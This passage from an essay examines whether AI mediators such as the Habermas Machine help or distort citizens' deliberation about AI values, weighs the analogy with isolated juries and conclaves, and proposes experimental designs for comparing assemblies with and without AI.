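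The evidence on whether AI summaries are fair is mixed. In the main Habermas Machine experiments, minorities made up 29 per cent of their groups on average. Tessler and colleagues placed each statement on a scale from "disagree" to "agree" and estimated that the first statements gave minority opinions a weight of 29 per cent, matching their share of the group. The weight rose to 36 per cent after participants criticised the statements. Other research, which Enríquez and colleagues cite, found that AI summaries under-represent minority views and change with the order in which the model receives the contributions. The round of criticism may matter more than who writes the summary, and a human mediator can also hold one.

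AI may also help people who say little in meetings. They can type their opinions in private, and software can translate for them, read text aloud or simplify technical briefings. An earlier study cited by Tessler and colleagues found that women contributed more to online debates when a chatbot took part. That conflicts with Parisi and colleagues' finding that AI did not make participation more equal, although they only counted messages and did not consider who was shy.

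AI help would deter some people from taking part. *The Almost Intelligent Revolution* (2026) describes a study of 1,850 people in Germany, who were less willing to join a deliberation if AI facilitated it, especially if they were already sceptical of AI. So both including and excluding AI can change who takes part. An organiser could measure this by mentioning AI help in a random half of the invitations and comparing who accepts.

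### Can a machine be a partner?

In the workshop draft *Talk to a Human . . . Speak to a Human*, Pressly (2026) argues that AI agents cannot be full partners in democratic deliberation, however good they become at it. Pressly imagines a free, publicly owned chatbot that reasons at least as well as people do and never loses patience. Citizens who deliberate together treat each other's reasons as those of an equal, and each can recognise that they might have been born in the other's position, but nobody could have been born a chatbot. The user can also close the app at any time, while the chatbot has no such power over the user, and the resulting laws can punish the citizen but not the chatbot.

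The last point is less simple for a panel on AI values, because the panel's decision would govern an AI system more directly than any law governs a citizen. But retraining a system is not the same as holding it to account, so the objection probably still holds. It is a good reason to refuse an AI system a vote or a seat on the panel, but a weaker reason to refuse its summary of the evidence, since panels also learn from sources that are not fellow citizens, such as books.

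Pressly also worries about this milder use, because people who rely on AI aids and mediators may come to expect different things of one another. This worry can be tested by experiment, unlike the question of whether a chatbot has the standing of a citizen. Researchers could have people practise arguing with a patient chatbot for a month, then observe how they treat a stubborn human.

### Agreement as a target

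The Habermas Machine looks for statements that people will endorse, which may not be the ones they would reach by reasoning. Nearly everyone on a panel might endorse "AI systems should be honest and compassionate with dying patients", but this doesn't settle what the system should do when honesty and compassion conflict. Noema's *Democracy Needs Friction To Function* argues that democracy has to manage real conflicts of values openly, while an AI system has to optimise for something, such as consensus.

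In *Toward an Artificial Deliberation?*, Volpe accepts that AI can help deliberation but sees problems with a machine that generates consensus, including for people's autonomy. Zaghouani (2026) reports in *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* that Volpe notes Habermas did not want deliberation organised around reaching consensus. In *Towards Automating Deliberation?*, Palomo Hernández (2025) objects that the machine's design gives people a secondary role.

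Tessler and colleagues reply that a group statement can describe a range of opinions, and that members may endorse it as a fair account of their disagreement. That is true, but the system still picks whichever statement it predicts members will like more, even if that is a vague compromise rather than an honest account of the dispute.

Enríquez and colleagues, who support AI help, distinguish AI that finds agreement in what people have already written from AI that writes the agreement itself. They say the second kind risks replacing human deliberation. They cite the Habermas Machine approvingly, though by their distinction it is the riskier kind. They prefer tools such as a chatbot that asks people to explain their reasons but adds no arguments. Enríquez tested one in 2025 and found that it made extreme positions less common without making people feel less in control.

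Researchers have tested this objection only in part. Members usually preferred the revised statement to the first one, and a separate experiment showed that this was because the revision used their criticisms. But in two-thirds of rounds, members said the final group statement expressed their current view better than the opinion they had written. The machine may have found better words for what they thought, or they may have adopted its wording because it was well written. Endorsement scores can't distinguish between these explanations. An organiser could test this by asking members a week later to defend the statement against someone who disagrees with it.

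### Steering by choice of words

A mediator can influence a group through what it repeats and how it phrases it. In Parisi and colleagues' charity experiment, groups gave a smaller share of their budget to one charity, the Global Fund for Women, when an AI system facilitated. The share was 3.8 percentage points lower with the summarising facilitator and 5.5 points lower with the other. The transcripts suggest that the AI systems restated members' proposals, including unusual ones, and so made them seem more official. The analysis was unplanned, but chance alone would produce a difference this large less than once in a thousand times, which is strong evidence even after allowing for 18 comparisons across nine charities and two facilitators. The study had no human facilitator, so it can't show whether a person would have steered the groups less.

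Tessler and colleagues also checked whether the AI mediator steered opinion. In an online assembly of 200 people chosen to represent the UK population, opinion moved in the same direction across groups on five of nine questions. For example, support for reducing the number of people in prison rose from 60 to 75 per cent. The same AI mediated every group, so it might have pushed them all one way. Groups whose statements leaned towards "agree" were not significantly more likely to move that way, which is reassuring, but the estimate was too imprecise to rule out a modest effect. The test also measured only which side a statement leaned to, so it could miss subtler word choices, such as calling a rule "protective" instead of "restrictive".

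The operator can also bias the wording. *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion* (2026) examined a feature on the social network X that uses the chatbot Grok to explain posts. On posts about abortion, its explanations favoured the pro-life side, and the researchers traced this to one part of X's instructions to the model. If an AI developer supplied the mediator for a panel on AI values, the panel would need to see the mediator's instructions, and someone independent should test how changing them affects the summaries.

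### Deliberating both ways

An organiser could have a panel deliberate and vote without AI, then get AI help, vote again, and publish both results. The help might be a list of objections to the panel's draft. If the system raised 40 objections and the members judged three of them new and serious enough to change the text, those three would be a direct measure of what the panel had missed without AI.

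Panel members who get AI help in a second stage of deliberation might have thought of some of the AI's ideas anyway with more time, so the organiser also needs panels that deliberate twice without AI. Suppose support for a rule rises from 50 to 62 per cent on the panels with AI help, and from 50 to 57 per cent on those without it. The AI then accounts for about 5 of the 12 percentage points.

If the order is reversed, so that a panel works with AI first and then without it, the organiser learns whether members can still explain and defend their conclusions without it. If support for those conclusions falls back to the level on panels that never had AI, the AI's effect depended on its presence. If support stays high, members may have understood and accepted the arguments, or may just be repeating them. The second stage can't show what they would have thought without AI, because the first stage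 still influences them.

Zaghouani proposes that AI map the opinions and draft statements, and that people then challenge individual clauses and decide whether to approve the text. Each clause would come with a record of whose contributions it probably drew on. The proposal is untested. A final human vote is a useful check on errors, but whoever writes the draft limits what people can choose, as with the ratification of the US Constitution.

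Parisi and colleagues avoided some of these problems by giving each group different charities in each round and randomizing the order. A panel with six questions could similarly discuss three with AI and three without, while a second panel did the reverse. Members couldn't reuse their answer to one question on the next, though they could still carry over a way of arguing.

In any of these designs, the first result should stay sealed until the second is ready, so that members don't feel bound to defend it. The organiser should also announce in advance which result will count. Otherwise a developer that receives two different texts can adopt the one it prefers and say that the panel wrote it.

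## The argument from precedent, premise by premise

The case for copying juries and conclaves is an argument by analogy with four premises.

1. These institutions keep outside influence out.
2. Keeping it out protects the decision.
3. Deliberation about values resembles their decisions in the respects that make isolation work.
4. The cost is bearable at the scale needed.

Therefore, AI-free deliberation about values can work the same way.

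Someone who accepts all four premises should accept the conclusion, but each premise is easiest to accept for a different institution. Conclaves are the best example of enforcement, while exams provide the clearest evidence that isolation protects a result. The Philadelphia delegates of 1787 did the work most like writing a standard for AI, but they weren't isolated. Instructing jurors takes the fewest resources, but some of them disobey. The argument needs one arrangement that satisfies all four premises, and none of these precedents does.

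### Keeping influence out, and whether that protects anything

Premise 1 is true of conclaves and well-guarded juries if "outside influence" means messages that arrive during deliberation. But the argument then shows only that a panel can avoid new contact with AI. An organiser who worries about AI cares about everything that has influenced the members' values, and much of that happened before they were isolated. If "outside influence" includes those earlier influences, premise 1 is false of every institution on the list.

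Even perfect isolation protects a decision only if the excluded material would, on balance, have made it worse. A court has grounds to think so, because a judge has examined a confession or previous conviction and ruled that the jury should not hear it. An organiser who bans AI excludes its arguments, good and bad, without having examined them.

Some of what the organiser excludes would have helped. In *Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection* (2026), researchers at Google DeepMind and MIT ran a randomised experiment with 1,173 Americans in 391 small groups. Before the discussion, some participants talked to a chatbot that helped them examine their views without pushing them towards an answer. Their groups then scored 0.31 standard deviations higher on an index of discussion quality than groups that had not prepared. They also scored 0.27 standard deviations higher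 than groups whose members had reflected without help, so most of the gain did not come from extra time to think. A better discussion can still reach a bad conclusion, but defending premise 2 requires a reason to think that losing this help is worth it.

### How a value question differs from a verdict

A jury answers a question that someone else has written, about whether a particular person did a particular thing. The question is narrow enough for a judge to decide what is relevant and exclude the rest. The question of what values an AI system should follow has no such limits. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (2026) criticises researchers who try to align AI with human values for rarely defining values at all. An organiser needs to establish what the question covers before she can exclude any briefing paper as irrelevant.

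A defender can reply that juries handle values too. Elster, in *Publicity and Secrecy in Juries*, lists the rightness of sentences and awards as a goal distinct from the factual accuracy of verdicts. *Embedding Explained Jury Verdicts* (2017) discusses "jury equity", in which jurors return a verdict against the law or the evidence. The reply is fair, but juries do some of their least reliable work when they put a number on a moral judgement. In the mock-jury experiments on damages, Schkade and colleagues found that individual jurors' dollar awards were erratic and that deliberation made the problem worse. One likely reason is that a sum of money has no upper limit and no obvious point at which it is enough. Open questions about values have even less structure than the question of how much to award.

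The organiser can narrow the question. "Should an AI system alert the police if a user appears to be planning a violent crime?" is almost as bounded as the question a jury decides. But someone has to choose it over "How much privacy should users have?", and people may answer differently when they are picturing a violent crime than when they are thinking about their own messages.

The evidence also differs. In court, both sides can challenge each item before the jury hears it, and a judge will usually excuse a juror who has personal knowledge of the case. But a panel on AI values needs people with personal knowledge. A man who looked after his dying father knows things about honesty and kindness that no briefing paper contains and nobody can vet in advance.

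People working on principles also have good reasons to consult others. *The Importance of Context and the Effect of Information and Deliberation* (Thompson, Escobar and colleagues, 2021) describes three citizens' juries that met in Scotland in 2013 and 2014 to decide on principles for wind farm development. Each jury met for two days, two or three weeks apart. The organisers balanced the witnesses and gave everyone a handbook. Between the two days, 88 per cent of the jurors looked for more information, in the handbook and the witnesses' written answers but also from friends, family and the internet. Asking your sister what she thinks is misconduct for a juror in a criminal trial, but it is sensible when the question is where wind farms should go or how an AI system should treat people like her.

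A verdict also concerns a past event, which the jury can't change. A standard for AI changes the systems, and the systems may then change the people who judge them. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) calls this "performative target shift". A panel could write a standard that suits its members perfectly and find three years later that it no longer does, partly because they have spent those years with systems built to follow it. So the deliberation has to be repeated, and each new panel comes from a population that has lived with AI for longer. Courts don't have this problem, because one jury's verdict doesn't make the next jury harder to isolate.

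Finally, people already accept that juries and conclaves have the right to decide. Inner Temple's *Social Context of the Law* describes a 2005 House of Lords ruling that a judge may never direct a jury to convict. The cardinals elect a pope under rules that their church has long accepted. An election has authority because every citizen can vote. It also requires less of people than a panel does, because voters choose from a list and need not agree on their reasons.

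A hundred people drawn by lot have no comparable authority. *Empowered minipublics for democratic renewal* summarises the philosopher Cristina Lafont's objection to giving such panels binding power. She argues that everyone else would have to defer blindly to people who are not like them, especially if the members had changed their minds while deliberating. Isolation could make this problem worse, because the public cannot follow the discussion that changed the members' minds.

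Premise 3 is therefore most plausible for narrow, new questions. Most jurors have never heard of the defendant, and many people have never considered whether a chatbot should call the police. The premise is least plausible for broad questions about honesty, loyalty or freedom, because people have been forming views on these all their lives.

### Who guards the room

The people who run an AI-free panel will probably use AI themselves. Someone who only collects the members' phones can do this without affecting the panel, just as a court officer can follow a trial in the newspapers without harming the jury, as long as he keeps quiet about it. But AI use matters for the organisers who word the question, the experts who brief the members and the facilitators who choose which remarks to write on the board, because the members deliberate about what these people produce.

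Even some researchers who study citizens' assemblies rely on AI. *Understanding Human Perception of Representation in Citizens' Assemblies* (2026) discloses the use of AI to find and summarise earlier work, polish drafts and help with analysis code, but not to generate research questions, arguments or experimental designs. Every expert who briefs a panel could disclose their use of AI just as precisely, but an AI search may still have missed an important study.

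Hiring someone to watch the experts doesn't solve the problem, because the watcher may use AI too. Courts deal with biased people by having them argue against each other, and the Scottish organisers did something similar by putting both advocates and opponents of wind farms on the board that oversaw the project. This protects well against partisanship but poorly against a shared blind spot, because if both sides prepared with the same chatbot, neither may notice what the chatbot left out.

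The best available answer is to publish enough for an outsider to redo the work, including the rejected wordings of the question, the witnesses who declined, every document the members saw and every disclosure of AI use. A critic who dislikes the result then has a reason to look for a study that was left out, and the records needed to find it. The panel will have finished by then, so publication does more to check the next panel than to protect this one.

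### A smaller job for the panel

Defenders can meet several of these objections by expecting less from isolation. Assemblies could be short and recur with new members, so that no single text has to remain in force for long. *From Clicks to Consensus* (2026) notes that Paris, Brussels and Copenhagen have made citizens' panels a permanent part of city government, so recurrence is practical, at least when members go home at night. If each assembly also answered one question from the previous assembly, the organiser could track how the answers changed, but not how much of the change was due to AI.

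A developer could also treat the panel's conclusions as advice to compare with the results of other methods. This answers Lafont, who thinks such panels should advise and encourage wider discussion. It also weakens the argument's conclusion, because the developer could ignore the panel's advice, whereas a jury's verdict settles the case.

The cost in premise 4 depends on what the panel is for. At the daily rate for the Casey Anthony jury, keeping 100 people in custody for ten days would cost $500,000, so four assemblies a year would cost $2 million. The 47 Scottish jurors received £170 each for their two days, about £8,000 in total, but they were not isolated. A developer could afford isolated panels for a sample of important questions, but not for each of the thousands of choices that go into a model's training, and nobody could say how many panels would be enough to represent every country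 and language.

Some researchers bring in AI because citizens' assemblies are expensive and hard to scale. *Decoding Alignment* (2025) criticises them for treating democracy as a problem of logistics. The criticism has some force, since the expense of assemblies does not show that AI can replace them, but holding many assemblies would still be expensive.

### Isolation as a source of acceptance

Perhaps isolation should be judged by whether it makes verdicts easier to accept, whether or not it makes them better. People may more readily accept a verdict if nobody could have improperly influenced the jurors. On this view, an AI-free assembly is worth holding because people who dislike its answer may still accept it. Political scientists call such acceptance "losers' consent", and *AI and Collective Decisions* (2026) describes it as a key challenge for any group that has to reach a shared decision.

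Some evidence suggests that keeping AI out would help. *Artificial Intelligence in Deliberation* (Jungherr and Rauchfleisch, 2025) reports the German experiment that found people less willing to join a deliberation run with AI. Each respondent read descriptions of six tasks, such as recruiting a balanced group or checking facts, with three assigned at random to AI and three to humans. Respondents also rated how fair and trustworthy each arrangement was and whether it left room for diverse views. AI got lower ratings, especially from people who already worried about it, so an AI-free assembly would probably reassure sceptics more than enthusiasts.

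Excluding AI completely may not be necessary, however. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (2025) describes an earlier German experiment on public administration, in which people considered decisions more legitimate when AI supported human officials than when it replaced them. Neither experiment tested whether people would accept a real decision that had gone against them, which is what losers' consent requires.

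On a more principled version of this view, acceptance is more than a matter of appearances. *Why and How to Do Science When AI Is Better at It* (2026) describes a hypothetical AI system that can predict an election's result with certainty. Announcing the predicted winner would still not replace the election, because the result's authority comes from citizens deliberating and voting. If decisions about values are similar, people have a reason to deliberate themselves even when a machine could predict exactly what they would say.

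Whether this survives once people learn of earlier influence depends largely on what the organiser promised. People accept elections although they know that campaigns have spent months trying to persuade voters. They might also accept an assembly whose members had used chatbots for years, if the organiser said so from the start. But if she advertised its conclusions as free of AI influence, and a journalist then found that most members had discussed the question with the developer's own chatbot the week before, the losers could reasonably say that she had misled them. It would be honest to claim only that the members did not use AI while they deliberated.

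Even that would not satisfy someone who believes chatbots have already changed what the whole population thinks, because that complaint is about the population rather than the assembly.

A survey could measure how many people think this way. Researchers would show people an assembly's decision and keep only those who disagreed with it. They would tell everyone that the members had deliberated without AI, and also tell a random half how often the members had used chatbots beforehand. If both halves were about equally willing to accept the decision, isolation could still make a decision acceptable to people who knew its limits. If the informed half were much less willing, the other half's acceptance would have depended on not knowing about the earlier chatbot use.

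### Two assemblies that disagree

Suppose an organiser randomly divides 200 people into two assemblies of 100. Both hear the same witnesses and consider whether an AI system should alert the police when a user seems to be planning a violent crime. One assembly works without AI, and 40 of its members vote yes. The other can question chatbots and uses an AI system to summarise its discussion, and 60 of its members vote yes.

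It is tempting to conclude that AI moved 20 people. If all 200 had voted independently, chance alone would produce a gap that large only about once in 200 tries. But members of an assembly listen to one another, so their votes are not independent. Statisticians allow for this by multiplying the variance of each assembly's result by

1 + (m − 1)ρ

where m is the number of members and ρ is the correlation between the votes of two members of the same assembly. If ρ is only 0.05, the variance is about six times as large, and chance would produce the 20-point gap about once in four tries.

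We cannot estimate ρ from two assemblies, one with AI and one without. Jamshidi-Naeini, Golzarri-Arroyo and colleagues (2023), in *Only one cluster per condition is an invalid design*, make this criticism of a Thai trial that gave one treatment for depression at one hospital and another at a second. Any difference in results could have come from the treatments or from the hospitals. Likewise, any difference between the assemblies could come from the use of AI or from differences in their members, facilitators and opening remarks.

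Groups can reach very different views without any AI. The three Scottish juries had the same question, the same facilitators and mostly the same witnesses. Thompson and colleagues measured the juries' support for wind power on a scale from −12 to 12.

| Jury | Local situation | Average at the start | Average at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aberfeldy | Large wind farm nearby | 4.3 | 2.3 |
| Coldstream | None built or planned | 2.7 | 0.9 |
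| Helensburgh | Small wind farm proposed | 0.4 | −8.2 |

The gap between the Aberfeldy and Helensburgh juries grew from about 4 points to more than 10. The juries were not matched, since they came from different towns, and several people with moderate views did not turn up in Helensburgh. Random assignment would remove the systematic differences between towns, but the juries could still differ by chance.

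Macy, Deri and colleagues (2019) show in *Opinion cascades and the unpredictability of partisan polarization* how much luck can affect which side a party takes. They randomly assigned Democrats and Republicans to ten separate "worlds" and asked them about 20 unfamiliar political issues. In eight of the worlds, participants could see which party had so far been more likely to agree with each statement. On 13 of the 20 issues, Democrats were more likely to agree in some worlds and Republicans in others. The answers of the first ten people in a world predicted how its parties would divide much better than the answers people gave when they could not see anyone else's. The design encouraged people to follow their party, so early answers may have less influence in an assembly that exchanges reasons. But the new, narrow questions that suit isolation best are also unfamiliar, and early speakers may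 have the most influence on unfamiliar questions.

*The marginal majority effect* (Gelastopoulos, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) shows when a chance lead can last among people who choose one after another and can see the earlier choices. Suppose that when options A and B are equally popular, 45 per cent of people choose A and 55 per cent choose B, a difference (d) of 0.10. Suppose also that the chance of choosing A rises from 35 to 55 per cent as A moves from just behind to just ahead, a jump (M) of 0.20. Once A is narrowly ahead, most newcomers choose it, so it may keep its lead for good even though people would otherwise prefer B. This can always happen when M is greater than d. Because d measures only what people would choose at a tie, neither option has to be the right answer, and the same thing could happen with values. Members who vote aloud in turn are the most exposed to this effect.

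The organiser can fix much of this without recruiting more people. *Assessing the Effects of a Real-Life Contact Intervention on Prejudice* cites a rule of thumb that such comparisons need at least eight to ten groups on each side. She could divide her 200 people into 20 panels of ten and have half of the panels work without AI. Custody for those 100 people would cost the same as for one large assembly, though she would need more rooms and facilitators. A private vote at the start would show whether the two sets of panels already differ.

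If the panels with AI then voted yes much more often than the others, she could conclude that using AI during deliberation had changed the result. She still could not say which answer was better, because there is no known correct answer to compare them with. Even if the panels with AI agreed more among themselves, that would not show their answer was better, because designers build some of these tools to produce agreement and others to moderate people's views, as *Can Generative AI help people navigate Radical Moral Disagreements?* (2026) points out.

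She also could not say that the AI-free answer shows what people think when AI has not influenced them. Random assignment gives both sets of panels about the same amount of earlier influence, so comparing their results cannot detect it. If chatbots had already moved everyone ten points towards yes, both results would include those ten points. Identical results would therefore not show that AI had no influence.

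The organiser could learn more from the members' reasons than from the vote totals. After voting, each panel could read the other panel's arguments in its members' own words. The panel that worked without AI may never have considered how often a system would report someone who was only writing a crime novel, or the other panel may never have asked what the police would do with the reports. If members change their votes after reading such a point, the panels disagreed partly because one of them had missed something. If members had already considered the point and vote as before, they probably disagree about how much privacy to give up for safety, and keeping AI out of another panel would not resolve that.
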